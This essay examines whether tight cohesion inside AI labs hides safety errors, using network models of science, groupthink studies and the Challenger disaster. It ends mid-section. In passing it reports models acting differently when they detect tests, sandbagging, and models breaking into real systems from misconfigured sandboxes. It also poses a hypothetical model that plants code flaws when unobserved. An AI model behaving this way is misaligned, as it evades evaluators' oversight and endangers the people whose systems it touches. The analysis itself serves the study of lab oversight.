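# Can tight cultural cohesion inside an AI lab make safety errors harder to catch?

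## What cohesion is, and how an AI lab decides that a model is safe

An AI lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models; the best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Before a lab releases a model, and often before its own staff start working with it, someone has to judge whether the danger is acceptably low, and this is mostly done by the lab's own people. Many of them joined out of a shared sense of mission, and they talk constantly and trust one another. Researchers who study groups call this closeness cohesion, and they have long disagreed about whether it makes a group better or worse at noticing its own mistakes.

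In an AI lab, closeness might lead staff to settle too early on a false assumption about what a model will do. It might equally help them find such an assumption, since people who trust each other and share a vocabulary can pass on an odd observation quickly. The evidence comes from mathematical models of scientific communities, studies of industrial accidents, research on organisations that run dangerous equipment with few accidents, and the record of the labs themselves. Far more has been published about Anthropic's culture than about that of OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and much of the record comes from anonymous or former staff.

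### From tests to a decision

A safety judgement begins with a list of dangers. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to mass harm: help with biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each, staff describe how the harm might come about and set thresholds, the levels of ability at which stronger safeguards are required. For example, a model crosses the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat.

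Staff then test the model's abilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, particularly when nobody is checking. In one published alignment assessment, Anthropic drew on reports from staff who had piloted the model, automated monitoring of internal use, a review of the training data and an automated audit of the model's behaviour. Testing continues as more people get access to the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a process in which researchers first keep a model in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other systems. Staff then use it internally, under alignment tests and close monitoring, before the public gets access.

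The tests in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* measure proxies for risk, because no test measures danger directly. The company treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model could do with better tools and prompting. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is therefore, in the company's words, "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

The lab then summarises its test results in a system card, which it publishes with the model. In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. In a risk report, the lab argues that the danger from its models is acceptably low. This is a kind of safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in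 a given context. The misalignment part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests on eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe and pervasive misbehaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company has thought of enough ways for things to go wrong. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues, while treating full safety cases as a goal to work towards.

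Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how people then make the decision. Internal experts draft the risk report, and colleagues, usually with some trusted outsiders, comment on its weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide. They send the decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors. The board and the trust have to approve the report only when the lab's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other developers already create. For a pilot report, Anthropic (2025) also asked for reviews from an internal stress-testing team and from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and published both.

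Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so these steps may have changed since. Less detail is public about Google DeepMind's process. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company plans, lists several internal councils at Google DeepMind that review and approve a response once a model reaches an alert threshold.

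None of these people are asking whether a model is harmless. Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain why the benefits justify the risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the company can declare the industry-wide risk unacceptably high and still proceed. Such a choice may be reckless, but it doesn't have to involve a false belief.

### Where shared assumptions enter

At each of these steps people have to take some things for granted, because no one can test everything at once. In a sandboxed hacking exercise, for example, the testers watch what the model does to the practice targets. They rarely ask whether the sandbox is isolated, because the exercise is designed on the assumption that it is. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a misconfiguration had left several such exercises connected to the open internet, where its models broke into real systems.

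Another assumption is that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A model that picks up signs of a test may not, and the test would then fail to predict its behaviour in use. OpenAI defines sandbagging as a model's tendency to perform significantly differently in safety tests than under real conditions. Anthropic lists, among the limitations of its August argument, that models may notice tests more often than the company believes. So staff know about this assumption in general, but they may still share a mistaken idea of how large the problem is, or too much confidence in one method of detecting it.

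Personal judgement matters most when tests are saturated, meaning that a model gets nearly everything right and the tests can no longer show the limit of its ability. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, notes that most of the company's tests of autonomous work were saturated. Anthropic therefore based its conclusion about ability, and in turn its conclusion about risk, mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. That same month, Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for automated research took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

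The value of a survey of sixteen people depends on how independently they think. Suppose each has a 30% chance of misjudging the model. If they judge independently, the chance that nine or more are wrong is less than 3%. If discussion has led them all to the same opinion, that chance is 30%, because the survey has counted one opinion sixteen times. This calculation doesn't show where Anthropic's sixteen fell between those extremes. Outsiders can read a lab's evidence differently from the lab itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

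One partial remedy is to write the assumptions down. When OpenAI accepts the risk that remains after safeguards, it records a justification, including the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate it. This works only for beliefs that staff recognize as assumptions.

### How a safety error differs from a bug

A safety error is a false belief, shared by the lab's decision-makers, about what a model will do or how well the lab has tested or contained it. A risk they take knowingly does not count, because it involves no false belief. One engineer's misunderstanding does not count either, until the lab relies on it in deciding what to do.

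People expect ordinary bugs, so engineers write checks for them, users complain about them, and somebody has the job of finding them. A safety error is a mistaken belief that a system is safe, and nobody looks for it because the people who would look share that belief. For example, engineers who believe a sandbox is sealed don't check it for leaks.

A bug and a safety error can occur together. Anthropic runs filters that stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that those filters did not run on a large number of contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The gap in coverage was a bug. If the people who approved models during those eleven months believed that the filters covered all traffic, they were also making a safety error, which would help explain why the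 bug lasted so long.

### Likeness, contact and loyalty

Cohesion can mean that staff think alike, that they talk to each other a lot, or that loyalty makes it hard to disagree. These often occur together, but they don't have to. For example, two strangers with the same training may reason identically, and colleagues who message each other all day may agree on very little.

A hypothetical case shows why it is useful to distinguish them. A team of six has to find out whether a new model will plant flaws in code when it thinks no one is watching. They run 2,000 trials on the code of a made-up company. The model never misbehaves, so they conclude that it is safe to let it work on the lab's own code. In fact, the model treats the made-up company as fake and would behave worse in real work. Ines, one of the six, has seen a transcript in which the model remarks that the company seems to have no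 customers.

All six are alike in having learned from the same handful of papers to look for test-awareness by searching transcripts for words such as "test" and "evaluation". The remark contains neither word, so the search misses it whichever of them runs it. But the same papers also taught them that models may behave differently in tests. A team of general software testers without that knowledge might see nothing in Ines's line, however varied their backgrounds.

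Dense communication can make an error harder or easier to catch. The clean result from the first 500 trials reaches everyone by lunch on Monday. Tomasz had meant to build a second set of trials from real company code, but he drops the plan because he now thinks it would waste a week. He would have built them if he hadn't heard the result until Friday. On the other hand, Ines may mention the odd line at the same lunch, and someone may remember a similar one from last month. Each would have dismissed a single odd line, but hearing about a second gives them a reason to investigate.

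Loyalty can keep Ines quiet. The release is four days away, she likes the team leader, and the leader has promised a result. Everyone in the room thinks the world is better off if this lab stays ahead. Raising one strange sentence would feel like letting them all down, so she lets it go. But loyalty can also make it harder to stay silent. If Ines cares about the team's purpose and trusts the leader not to hold a delay against her, she may well speak sooner than a contractor who mainly wants to be paid.

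The remedy depends on the cause. If the six think too much alike, urging them to speak up achieves nothing, because none of them has the doubt; the team needs somebody who trained elsewhere. If loyalty is keeping them quiet, someone on the team already has the doubt, and a newcomer with an unusual background will soon learn to keep quiet too. If the problem is contact, it might help more to tell Tomasz nothing for a week.

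### Agreeing too early, and disagreeing for long enough

Tomasz's abandoned trials are a case of premature consensus, which is agreement that a group reaches before it has tested the alternatives enough to justify rejecting them. The conclusion may still be true, because the term describes only how the group reached it. If the model had been well-behaved after all, the team would still have agreed too early, but it would have been right by luck. Such lucky cases rarely come to light, so it is hard to tell from a lab's results how often its staff agree too soon.

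A lab eventually has to decide, so it needs transient diversity, which is disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test the alternatives and then gives way to agreement. Tomasz's dissent is worth the week if his trials reveal the misbehaviour and the team accepts the result. But if he is still holding out after ten rounds of good evidence against him, the leaders will probably decide without him. How long disagreement should last depends on how much time and money another test would take and how bad it would be to be wrong. A team with a release date feels the burden of another test more keenly than the risk of being wrong.

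What cohesion does to this process is the subject of four competing views:

- Close contact ends inquiry too early: when everyone sees every result at once, as in some mathematical models of science, a misleading early result can win over the whole group before anyone has tried the alternatives.
- Loyalty and habit hide warning signs: somebody notices the trouble but keeps quiet, or has seen it so often without disaster that it no longer looks like trouble.
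- A close-knit culture catches more errors: people who trust each other and talk all the time report small oddities early, and their colleagues understand the report.
- Money, rank and secrecy matter more than cohesion: errors survive because of commercial pressure, because the people who know do not decide, or because those who could object never see the data.

Explanations for a missed safety error differ on whether anyone inside the lab had doubts. If close contact ended inquiry, a search of the lab's messages after the error comes to light should turn up little, because the person who might have run the awkward test never ran it. If loyalty or habit was to blame, the messages should contain a warning. The explanations also differ on whether trust makes it easier or harder for Ines to raise a problem that would spoil the week of people she likes. A third difference is what would happen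 if the lab replaced its staff with strangers who have little in common, but kept the same investors and release date. Anyone who attributes the errors to money and rank expects much the same errors again.

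## The view that close contact ends inquiry too early

When colleagues share every result, one misleading early test can put all of them off a good idea, even if they reason well and feel free to speak their minds.

The philosopher Kevin Zollman developed this view in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), using a computer simulation based on a model that the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published in 1998. Simulated researchers who saw fewer of each other's results found the truth more often but took longer. Philosophers call this the Zollman effect. The effect depends on the details of the model, and philosophers disagree about how often the conditions for it hold outside simulations.

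### A choice between two options

The model is a bandit problem in which each researcher chooses between two options. Everyone knows that option A succeeds half the time. Option B is new, and nobody knows whether it succeeds a little more often than A, with probability 0.5 + e, or a little less often, with probability 0.5 − e. Each researcher starts with some degree of belief, between 0 and 1, that B is better.

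In every round, researchers whose belief in B is above 0.5 try B a fixed number of times, n, and the rest try A n times. They then look at their own results and those of their neighbours, the people whose results they can see. They revise their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Everyone is a neighbour of everyone else in a complete network, while each person has only two neighbours in a cycle.

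Suppose somebody tries B n times and succeeds s times. If B is the better option, the probability of that exact run of results is (0.5 + e)^s × (0.5 − e)^(n − s). If B is the worse option, the two rates change places. Dividing the first probability by the second shows how far the results should move anyone who sees them. They should multiply their odds on B (the probability that B is better, divided by the probability that it is worse) by:

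((0.5 + e) / (0.5 − e))^(2s − n)

The exponent is the number of successes minus the number of failures. The odds on B rise when there are more successes than failures, and do not change when the numbers are equal.

Results from A don't change these odds, because A succeeds half the time whether B is good or bad. Once everyone chooses A, the group gets no more evidence about B and stays with A permanently, even if B is better. People who wrongly favour B keep trying it, and its failures eventually change their minds. The only permanent mistake a group can make in this model is therefore to give up on B when B is better.

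### One bad week

Suppose four researchers at a lab want the best way to find flaws that a model has hidden in code. Method A finds half of them. Method B is new and finds either 60% or 40%, so e is 0.1 and the fraction in the formula is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. B actually finds 60%. Each week, each researcher tries one method on ten practice flaws. Ruth thinks the probability that B is better is 0.55, Omar 0.6, Petra 0.8 and Juan 0.7. All four probabilities are above 0.5, so they all try B.

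Ruth finds only three of the ten flaws. A researcher using a method that finds 60% of flaws will do this badly about one week in eighteen. Ruth's three successes and seven failures multiply the odds on B by 1.5^−4, or about 0.2. The others find five each, which leaves the odds unchanged.

If all four see everything, they all apply that factor, and even Petra, the most confident, drops from 0.8 to 0.44. The next week they all go back to A and never try B again. None of them has reasoned badly or gone along with the others to fit in.

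Suppose instead that they sit in a circle in the order Ruth, Omar, Petra, Juan, and each sees only the results of the people on either side. Petra is opposite Ruth and never hears about the bad week, so she stays at 0.8 and tries B again. If she finds six flaws in ten, which is average for B, the odds on B rise by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25, for everyone who sees her results. That is enough to bring Juan back to B after one week, while Omar, who had less confidence to begin with, needs a second such week. The table shows each person's belief that B is better, assuming that Juan also finds six when he returns to B.

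| | Start | Everyone shares: after the bad week | Neighbours only: after the bad week | Neighbours only: one week later | Neighbours only: two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Omar | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Petra | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Juan | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.84 |

The seating plan doesn't guarantee success. If Petra had found three flaws in her second week, she would have given up on B too, and no one would have been left working on it. The cycle only gave the group one more chance to see a typical result. If B had been the worse method, the cycle would also have wasted some of Petra's time by keeping her on it longer.

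### Which networks get it right

Bala and Goyal studied an infinite line of people, each of whom sees only the person on either side. Under mild assumptions about what people believe at the start, everyone in the line always ends up choosing the better option. But when they added a "royal family", a small group whose results everyone sees, this was no longer guaranteed, because a run of bad luck in the family could mislead everyone at once.

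To find out whether anything similar happens in small groups, Zollman ran 10,000 simulations for each size and type of network, with B always the better option. The cycle succeeded most often at every size, followed by the wheel, which is a cycle plus one person at the hub who exchanges results with everyone, and then the complete network. The complete network did worse than the wheel despite having no hub, so poor results don't require a central figure like the royal family.

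He then examined every possible network of three to six people. Among the six-person networks, density, the share of possible links that exist, best predicted success, and sparser networks did better. Whether a few people held most of the links made no difference. If the same holds in a lab, the problem would be the amount of sharing rather than the influence of one chief scientist.

Zollman also compared the complete six-person network with the most reliable one. After disappointing results from B, four times as many people changed their minds in the complete network. When only one person was still trying B, that person was almost three times as likely to give it up in the next round if the network was complete. But good results also spread faster in the complete network. The five fastest networks were all complete or nearly so, whereas four of the five most reliable had so few links that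 removing any one would have split the group in two. Zollman left open whether speed or reliability matters more, because that depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be compared with a late one.

### The ulcer story

In 2010 Zollman gave the example of stomach ulcers, which researchers once explained in two ways, by acid and by bacteria. In 1954 a prominent American gastroenterologist named Palmer published a study of more than a thousand people and reported no bacteria in their stomachs. His staining method was unsuitable for detecting the kind that causes ulcers. On the usual account, so many people read and believed the study that research on bacteria stopped for about thirty years. Then Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, the main cause of the disease, and won a Nobel Prize for the discovery. If that account is right, Palmer's study caused the same problem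 as Ruth's bad week, but across a whole profession.

The evidence now counts against the view that researchers pursued the bacterial and acid hypotheses of ulcers side by side until Palmer's study changed the situation. Šešelja and Straßer note in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* that many histories give this account. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those went into any detail, while 145 contained the word "acid" or a word derived from it. Palmer's study is therefore very unlikely to have caused researchers to abandon the bacterial hypothesis, since so few were still pursuing it.

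Radomski and colleagues point to several other reasons for the bacterial theory's decline. Early bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes, and nobody could reproduce their findings. An operation that reduced stomach acid seemed to work. During the Second World War, ulcers became common among soldiers, and many doctors attributed them to stress. Researchers were therefore weighing many possible causes rather than choosing between A and B. Radomski and colleagues searched only English-language journals in one database, so they could have missed a livelier debate elsewhere, but their search is still much better evidence than the usual account had.

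The case also raises a doubt about the model, because when a flawed result spreads widely, more people could spot the flaw. Two researchers had already warned about the staining method in a paper that Palmer cited. Simulated researchers can't spot such flaws, because they count successes and failures without checking whether somebody used the wrong stain. In the example of the four researchers, Omar might have looked at Ruth's bad week and noticed that she had set the method up wrongly.

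So the best-known historical example of the Zollman effect fails, and Radomski and colleagues think another may be hard to find. Scientists sometimes abandon good hypotheses, but usually some hold out and a controversy follows. The ulcer researchers probably did give up on bacteria too soon, but not because of close contact. Šešelja and Straßer argue that the bacterial hypothesis was still worth pursuing in the 1950s.

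### Where the effect disappears

Zollman wrote that the ranking of the networks stayed the same whatever the difference between the two options. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, tried many more settings and found that the effect is much more limited. In Zollman's simulations, B succeeded with probability 0.501, compared with 0.5 for A. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials each per round, the cycle's advantage fell below two percentage points when B's rate was 0.51 and disappeared at 0.525.

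The formula shows why such small changes matter. When B succeeds with probability 0.501, a batch of 1,000 trials yields 501 successes on average, but luck typically shifts the count by about 16 in either direction. An average batch raises the odds on B by less than 1%, so luck usually affects the odds more than B's real advantage does. At 0.525, the average is 525 successes, and an average batch multiplies the odds by about 150. A group with evidence this strong soon finds the right answer, however its members share the evidence.

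Group size also matters. With 100 researchers and B's rate back at 0.501, the complete network found the better option 99.12% of the time and took about 20 rounds on average. The cycle found it 100% of the time but took about 1,977 rounds on average. If a round took a day, the cycle would take more than five years instead of three weeks, for an improvement of less than one percentage point.

The effect is also larger when each batch of data is smaller, because small batches are misleading more often. Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that less contact helps only when a question is hard, meaning that the options are nearly equal, few people are working on it and each of them has little data. They never saw the effect reverse in this model, but over most of the range they tried, cutting links slowed the group down with no benefit. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of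 research on groups, describes a similar pattern, in which densely connected groups do best on easy problems and sparser ones do best on hard problems.

The effect can reverse if researchers sometimes try the option they think is worse. Kummerfeld and Zollman showed this in 2016 with groups of eight, in a model where one option always paid nothing and the other paid a small amount on average but varied widely. In a version that Rosenstock and colleagues ran, the cycle earned more when researchers tried the option they thought worse 5% of the time, but the complete network earned more when they did so 35% of the time. With that much experimenting, the group keeps producing evidence about both options, and someone who sees all of it has more evidence to judge from. These differences also shrank once the better option became easier to recognise.

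Philosophers therefore disagree about what such simulations can show about real researchers. Radomski and colleagues agree with several critics, including Frey and Šešelja, that people should draw only modest conclusions from highly simplified models until someone has tested the results against real data. Rosenstock and colleagues treat the Zollman effect as something that might happen, which gives a reason to look for it in real groups. On that reading, the effect can't justify telling a lab's staff to talk less, but it does give a reason to look for hard questions on which nobody is still testing the alternative.

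### Other ways to keep somebody testing

Hiding evidence from people seems an odd response to a shortage of evidence. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest instead that some researchers keep working on both options even when one looks worse, or that the group set a minimum amount of data to collect before it drops an idea. In the example of the hidden flaws, a rule against abandoning B before 200 trials would have kept the four researchers testing it for five weeks, and Ruth's three successes would have been a small part of the total.

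Jonard, Reijula and Marengo (2025), in *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks*, compared five influences on whether a group settles too early:

- how many links there are between its members;
- how many members it has;
- how strongly they hold their initial beliefs;
- whether they learn by methods that adapt as they go;
- whether there are weak ties.

Reducing the number of links was only one possible remedy. Greater accuracy also often required a lot of resources. A lab that doubles the number of people on a question, or keeps three on an approach that looks like a failure, has to take them from other work.

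Stubbornness is perhaps the easiest of these remedies. In his 2010 version of the model, Zollman found that strong initial beliefs can protect a group much as a sparse network does, because one batch of misleading results no longer changes anyone's mind. But if stubborn people also see few of each other's results, they may go on disagreeing long after the evidence should have settled the matter. Stubborn people are therefore most useful in a group that shares everything. In *Can confirmation bias improve group learning*, Gabriel and O'Connor similarly found that a moderate amount of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, helped their simulated groups learn. In other versions of their model, however, it split the group into opposing camps.

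People could also share less often without hiding anything important. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) describes simulated teams of agents that search for a target and tell each other what they believe. Teams that constantly exchanged detailed beliefs did fairly well, but they often agreed quickly on a wrong location. Teams did best when agents sent a message only if they had learned something new. These teams sent 98% fewer messages and found the target more often, though their successful searches took longer. For a lab, this might mean announcing new findings without repeating last week's opinions at every meeting.

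All of these remedies face the problem that testing an unpopular option takes one person's time but benefits everybody. Tomasz's second set of trials, for example, would take him a week, while the whole lab would benefit if they revealed the misbehaviour. Zollman's *Beliefs and Social Networks* (2025) describes this sort of exploration as a public good, which individuals acting alone may not supply enough of. The problem would remain even if the lab cut half its communication links, so somebody may have to assign Tomasz the trials.

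### Which safety questions fit the model

According to Zollman's survey of the field, there is no general answer to whether more connections improve a group's beliefs. Much depends on whether people have to look for evidence or it reaches them regardless of what they believe. Close contact can end inquiry in the way the bandit model describes only if people have to look for evidence.

*Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) is a recent example of the other situation. It simulates pluralist agents, which keep two rival theories in mind at once. The theories were historical accounts of burning, one based on oxygen and the other on a substance called phlogiston. After 80 rounds the evidence turned in favour of oxygen, but only four of the 24 agents could see this clearly. The other twenty were convinced when agents told each other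 how strongly they favoured each theory, but were still unconvinced at the end of the simulation when agents shared only what each theory predicts. With both kinds of sharing, the change spread faster in a complete network than in a cycle. But these agents did not choose their own experiments, so early disappointing results could not cut off the evidence.

Some safety errors can come to light even when everyone at a lab shares them. Suppose the staff wrongly agree that a new model rarely refuses harmless requests. Once the model is public, users will complain whatever the staff expected, and the faster those complaints spread through the lab, the better. The same is true of any failure that is common and easy to recognise. But someone has to be checking the incoming evidence. Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on contractors' chats for about eleven months, despite heavy use.

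Rare misbehaviour is closer to Zollman's hard case. Suppose a model does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks. A team that runs 2,000 trials has an 82% chance of seeing nothing, so its results will usually match those from a harmless model. A clean result like this led Tomasz to drop his more realistic trials. Deployment would produce many more cases, but staff may not recognise them if the model misbehaves mainly when it detects no oversight. If the harm is severe, the first clear evidence could be an accident.

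The model of inquiry best fits a lab's choice between research methods. Suppose a lab is testing two techniques for detecting deception in AI models, and the less familiar one does badly in its first trials. If everyone drops it, the lab learns nothing more about it, even after releasing an AI model to the public. The number that matters in the model of inquiry is how many people are producing results on this question, which may be only four or five even in a large lab. Researchers at universities or other labs may carry on with the technique, as Petra did, as long as they have AI models good enough to test it on.

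This view only partly fits tests of dangerous abilities. If the first attempts to get a model to carry out a cyberattack fail, staff may conclude that it can't, and stop looking for better prompts and tools. But labs usually test again when they have a new model, whatever they concluded about the last one. Like the experimenting in Kummerfeld and Zollman's simulation, these repeated tests keep producing evidence about an ability that everyone has stopped worrying about. They don't bring back a type of test that the lab has dropped, though.

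New models also make old answers less reliable. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2024), in *Learning, Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments*, studied groups in which the best choice changes over time. If everyone does what currently works best, the group is slow to notice a change, and fast communication makes it harder to keep anyone trying other options. A lab might correctly conclude that its current model can't tell tests from real use. If all its staff then stop checking, they may not notice when a later model can.

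The view doesn't explain every error that goes unnoticed in a close group. In the hacking exercises that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet, one attempt to open an outside website from inside the sandbox could have exposed the problem. Testers didn't need to detect a small difference in noisy data. In the bandit model, everyone knows from the start that B exists and misleading results put them off it, whereas testers who assume that a sandbox is sealed have no results about it. If they all made that assumption because they had the same training, the problem is their similarity, and seeing less of each other's work wouldn't have helped.

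Contact can also mislead people when they share conclusions without the evidence behind them. Economists call the result an information cascade, and Zollman explains it with a bag of red and blue marbles. People take turns drawing three marbles in private and then say aloud which colour they think is more common. Suppose the first three people all say red, and the fourth draws two blue and one red. The first person must have drawn at least two reds, which cancels out the fourth person's draw, and the second announcement tips the balance slightly towards red. So the fourth says red as well, as does everyone after that, and the group never finds out if the later draws are mostly blue.

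Something similar could happen in a survey like the one Anthropic used to judge its models' research ability, if the sixteen respondents had heard one another's verdicts before answering. Sharing verdicts helped in the simulation by Hallgren and colleagues, but those agents shared how confident they were and kept receiving their own evidence. A one-word verdict announced once conveys much less. Staff who share their transcripts along with their conclusions give colleagues a chance to disagree.

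Even on questions that fit the model well, a lab has less time than Zollman's simulated groups. He counted a group as successful if it eventually agreed on the better option, however many rounds that took. A lab with a release date may have time for only a few rounds of tests, and a sparse group might still be divided by then. The leaders would have to choose without an agreed answer, perhaps based on whichever results they happened to have seen. With four weeks left, the lab would probably do better to share all results with everyone and pay one person to keep testing B.

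## The view that loyalty and habit hide warning signs

Zollman's simulated researchers report every result and always act on what they believe. People at work often do neither, because they are loyal to colleagues or have grown used to a defect.

The loyalty explanation comes from the psychologist Irving Janis, who first presented his theory of groupthink in 1971. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the habit explanation by studying the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Experiments give little support to Janis's claim that close groups decide badly. Vaughan's account has much richer evidence, but most of it comes from one organisation.

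### Groupthink and its test record

Janis used the term groupthink for what happens when a close group's drive for agreement overrides its appraisal of the alternatives. He built the theory from government decisions that ended badly, such as the American failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor and the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He compared them with two that he thought went well, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. In *Group think*, he argues that the more amiable and loyal the members of a policy-making group are, the more likely they are to stop thinking critically.

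Janis considered cohesion the most important condition in his theory, but he also listed little contact with outside experts, a leader who promotes a preferred answer, and the lack of a methodical way to compare options. He later added a shared ideology, stress from an outside threat, and low self-esteem. An AI lab with a common mission, strong rivals and a release date seems to meet at least some of these conditions.

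Janis also described eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable, take their own morality for granted, explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They keep doubts to themselves, mistake silence for agreement and pressure anyone who dissents. Some act as "mindguards" and shield the group from unwelcome information. Such a group considers few alternatives and neglects the risks of the one it prefers.

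*Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reviewed eleven laboratory experiments on Janis's theory. Researchers had made some groups closer than others by putting friends together, by telling members that their personalities matched, or by using students who had already worked as a team. Several experiments found that closeness made no difference. In Leana's 1985 experiment, members of the less cohesive groups held back more, the reverse of Janis's prediction. *Group Cohesiveness and Quality of Decision-Making* (Mullen and colleagues, 1994) pooled nine experiments and found no overall effect of cohesion on the quality of decisions. Closeness may have done some harm in large groups held together by members' liking for each other rather than by commitment to the task or pride in the group.

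Studies of historical cases have had similar results. Tetlock and colleagues analysed ten political decisions and found that faults in a group's structure and procedures strongly predicted a drive for agreement, while cohesion predicted it only weakly. McCauley studied eight decisions by cohesive groups and classed two as free of groupthink, so cohesion couldn't explain why only some of these groups fell into groupthink.

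*Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) reports that researchers had carried out fewer than two dozen empirical studies of groupthink in 25 years. Few of the experiments produced the bad decisions that are supposed to characterize groupthink, and none confirmed the theory's whole chain from conditions to symptoms to defects in decision-making. Turner and Pratkanis attribute the theory's popularity partly to its intuitive appeal.

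The experiments may have been too mild to test Janis's theory fairly. Turner and colleagues argued that most of them never got people to see themselves as a group. In their own experiment, they gave members group labels and had them discuss what they had in common. They also told some groups that a video of a poor performance would be shown in training classes. Closely knit groups under this threat made poor decisions, but did better if they had an excuse ready in case they failed. Still, having a group label for an afternoon only weakly resembles working for years on a shared mission.

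The part of the theory about leaders has the best support. Groups with directive leaders generally mentioned fewer facts or proposed fewer solutions. When the leader stated a preference early, Leana's groups tended to accept it, although their members privately agreed with it less. This matches the case of Ines, whose leader had already promised a result. But researchers have mostly shown that such leaders affect discussion, and several found no harm to the decision itself. Some evidence also suggests that methodical procedures help. In Callaway and Esser's experiment, highly cohesive groups without such procedures made the worst decisions, though this result appeared only when the researchers regrouped their data by how close the members said they felt.

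### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew. The rubber-like O-rings meant to seal the joints of its booster rockets had failed, and hot gas burned through.

Groupthink was the dominant explanation for the Challenger launch until 1996, according to Astronomy's *Looking back at the space shuttle Challenger disaster*. Esser and Lindoerfer had coded 88 statements from the presidential commission's report, and twice as many pointed towards groupthink as against it. But the report was a poor source, as Vaughan (2004) describes in *Theorizing disaster*. She worked from an archive of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and repeatedly found that they contradicted the commission's summary. The commission's testimony was also selective. Fifteen working engineers took part in a teleconference on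 the eve of the launch, but the commission called only the seven who had opposed launching to testify.

Vaughan reconstructed the decisions about the space shuttle boosters from 1977 onwards and found that they followed a repeating pattern. After a flight, engineers would find that gas had eroded an O-ring and treat the damage as a sign of danger. They would then analyse it, conclude that the joint could tolerate that much erosion, and reclassify it as an acceptable risk. The first such decision set a numerical standard, which became a precedent when the next mission returned safely. Over the years, engineers and managers accepted more and more erosion in the same way. Vaughan calls this process, in which repeated warning signs come to look normal to the people who deal with them, the normalisation of deviance.

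The warnings were harder to interpret at the time than they seem in hindsight. Engineers would try a fix, several flights would come back undamaged, and the problem would seem solved. Some damage had causes that seemed unlikely to recur. Later, damage became so frequent that people came to see it as normal.

Vaughan had begun by looking for misconduct. She picked the three most controversial rule violations in the commission's report and found that all three complied with NASA's rules. In 1985, for instance, managers placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters after severe damage, then waived it before every remaining flight that year. The commissioners thought the managers had ignored the rule, but a waiver at NASA was a signed record that engineers had done an extra review and justified an exception. Similarly, the engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned of "catastrophe" in a memo, but his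 colleagues used that word as an official category covering more than 700 shuttle parts.

Vaughan blames shared routines because managers and engineers had the same professional training, and both expected to trade safety against cost and schedule as an ordinary part of the job. "We are all engineers by training, so by training we think alike," one manager told her. Another manager spent more time on the boosters' parachutes than on the O-rings, because a failed parachute meant losing an expensive booster at sea. The engineers had written the risk assessments themselves, so nobody had to bully them into accepting the O-ring erosion.

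The damage was common knowledge at NASA and no one hid it, but the uncertainty about it disappeared as reviews moved up the hierarchy. At the lowest level of pre-launch review, people argued all day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the charts had been cut to two pages and the discussion to ten minutes. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, because the way NASA divided up the work kept those who might have intervened from seeing how serious the problem was.

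### The night before the launch

The day before the launch, Allan McDonald of Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, heard that the temperature might fall to 18°F (−8°C) by morning. He recalls in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* that he feared the O-rings wouldn't work properly. Thirty-four people at three sites then joined an emergency teleconference.

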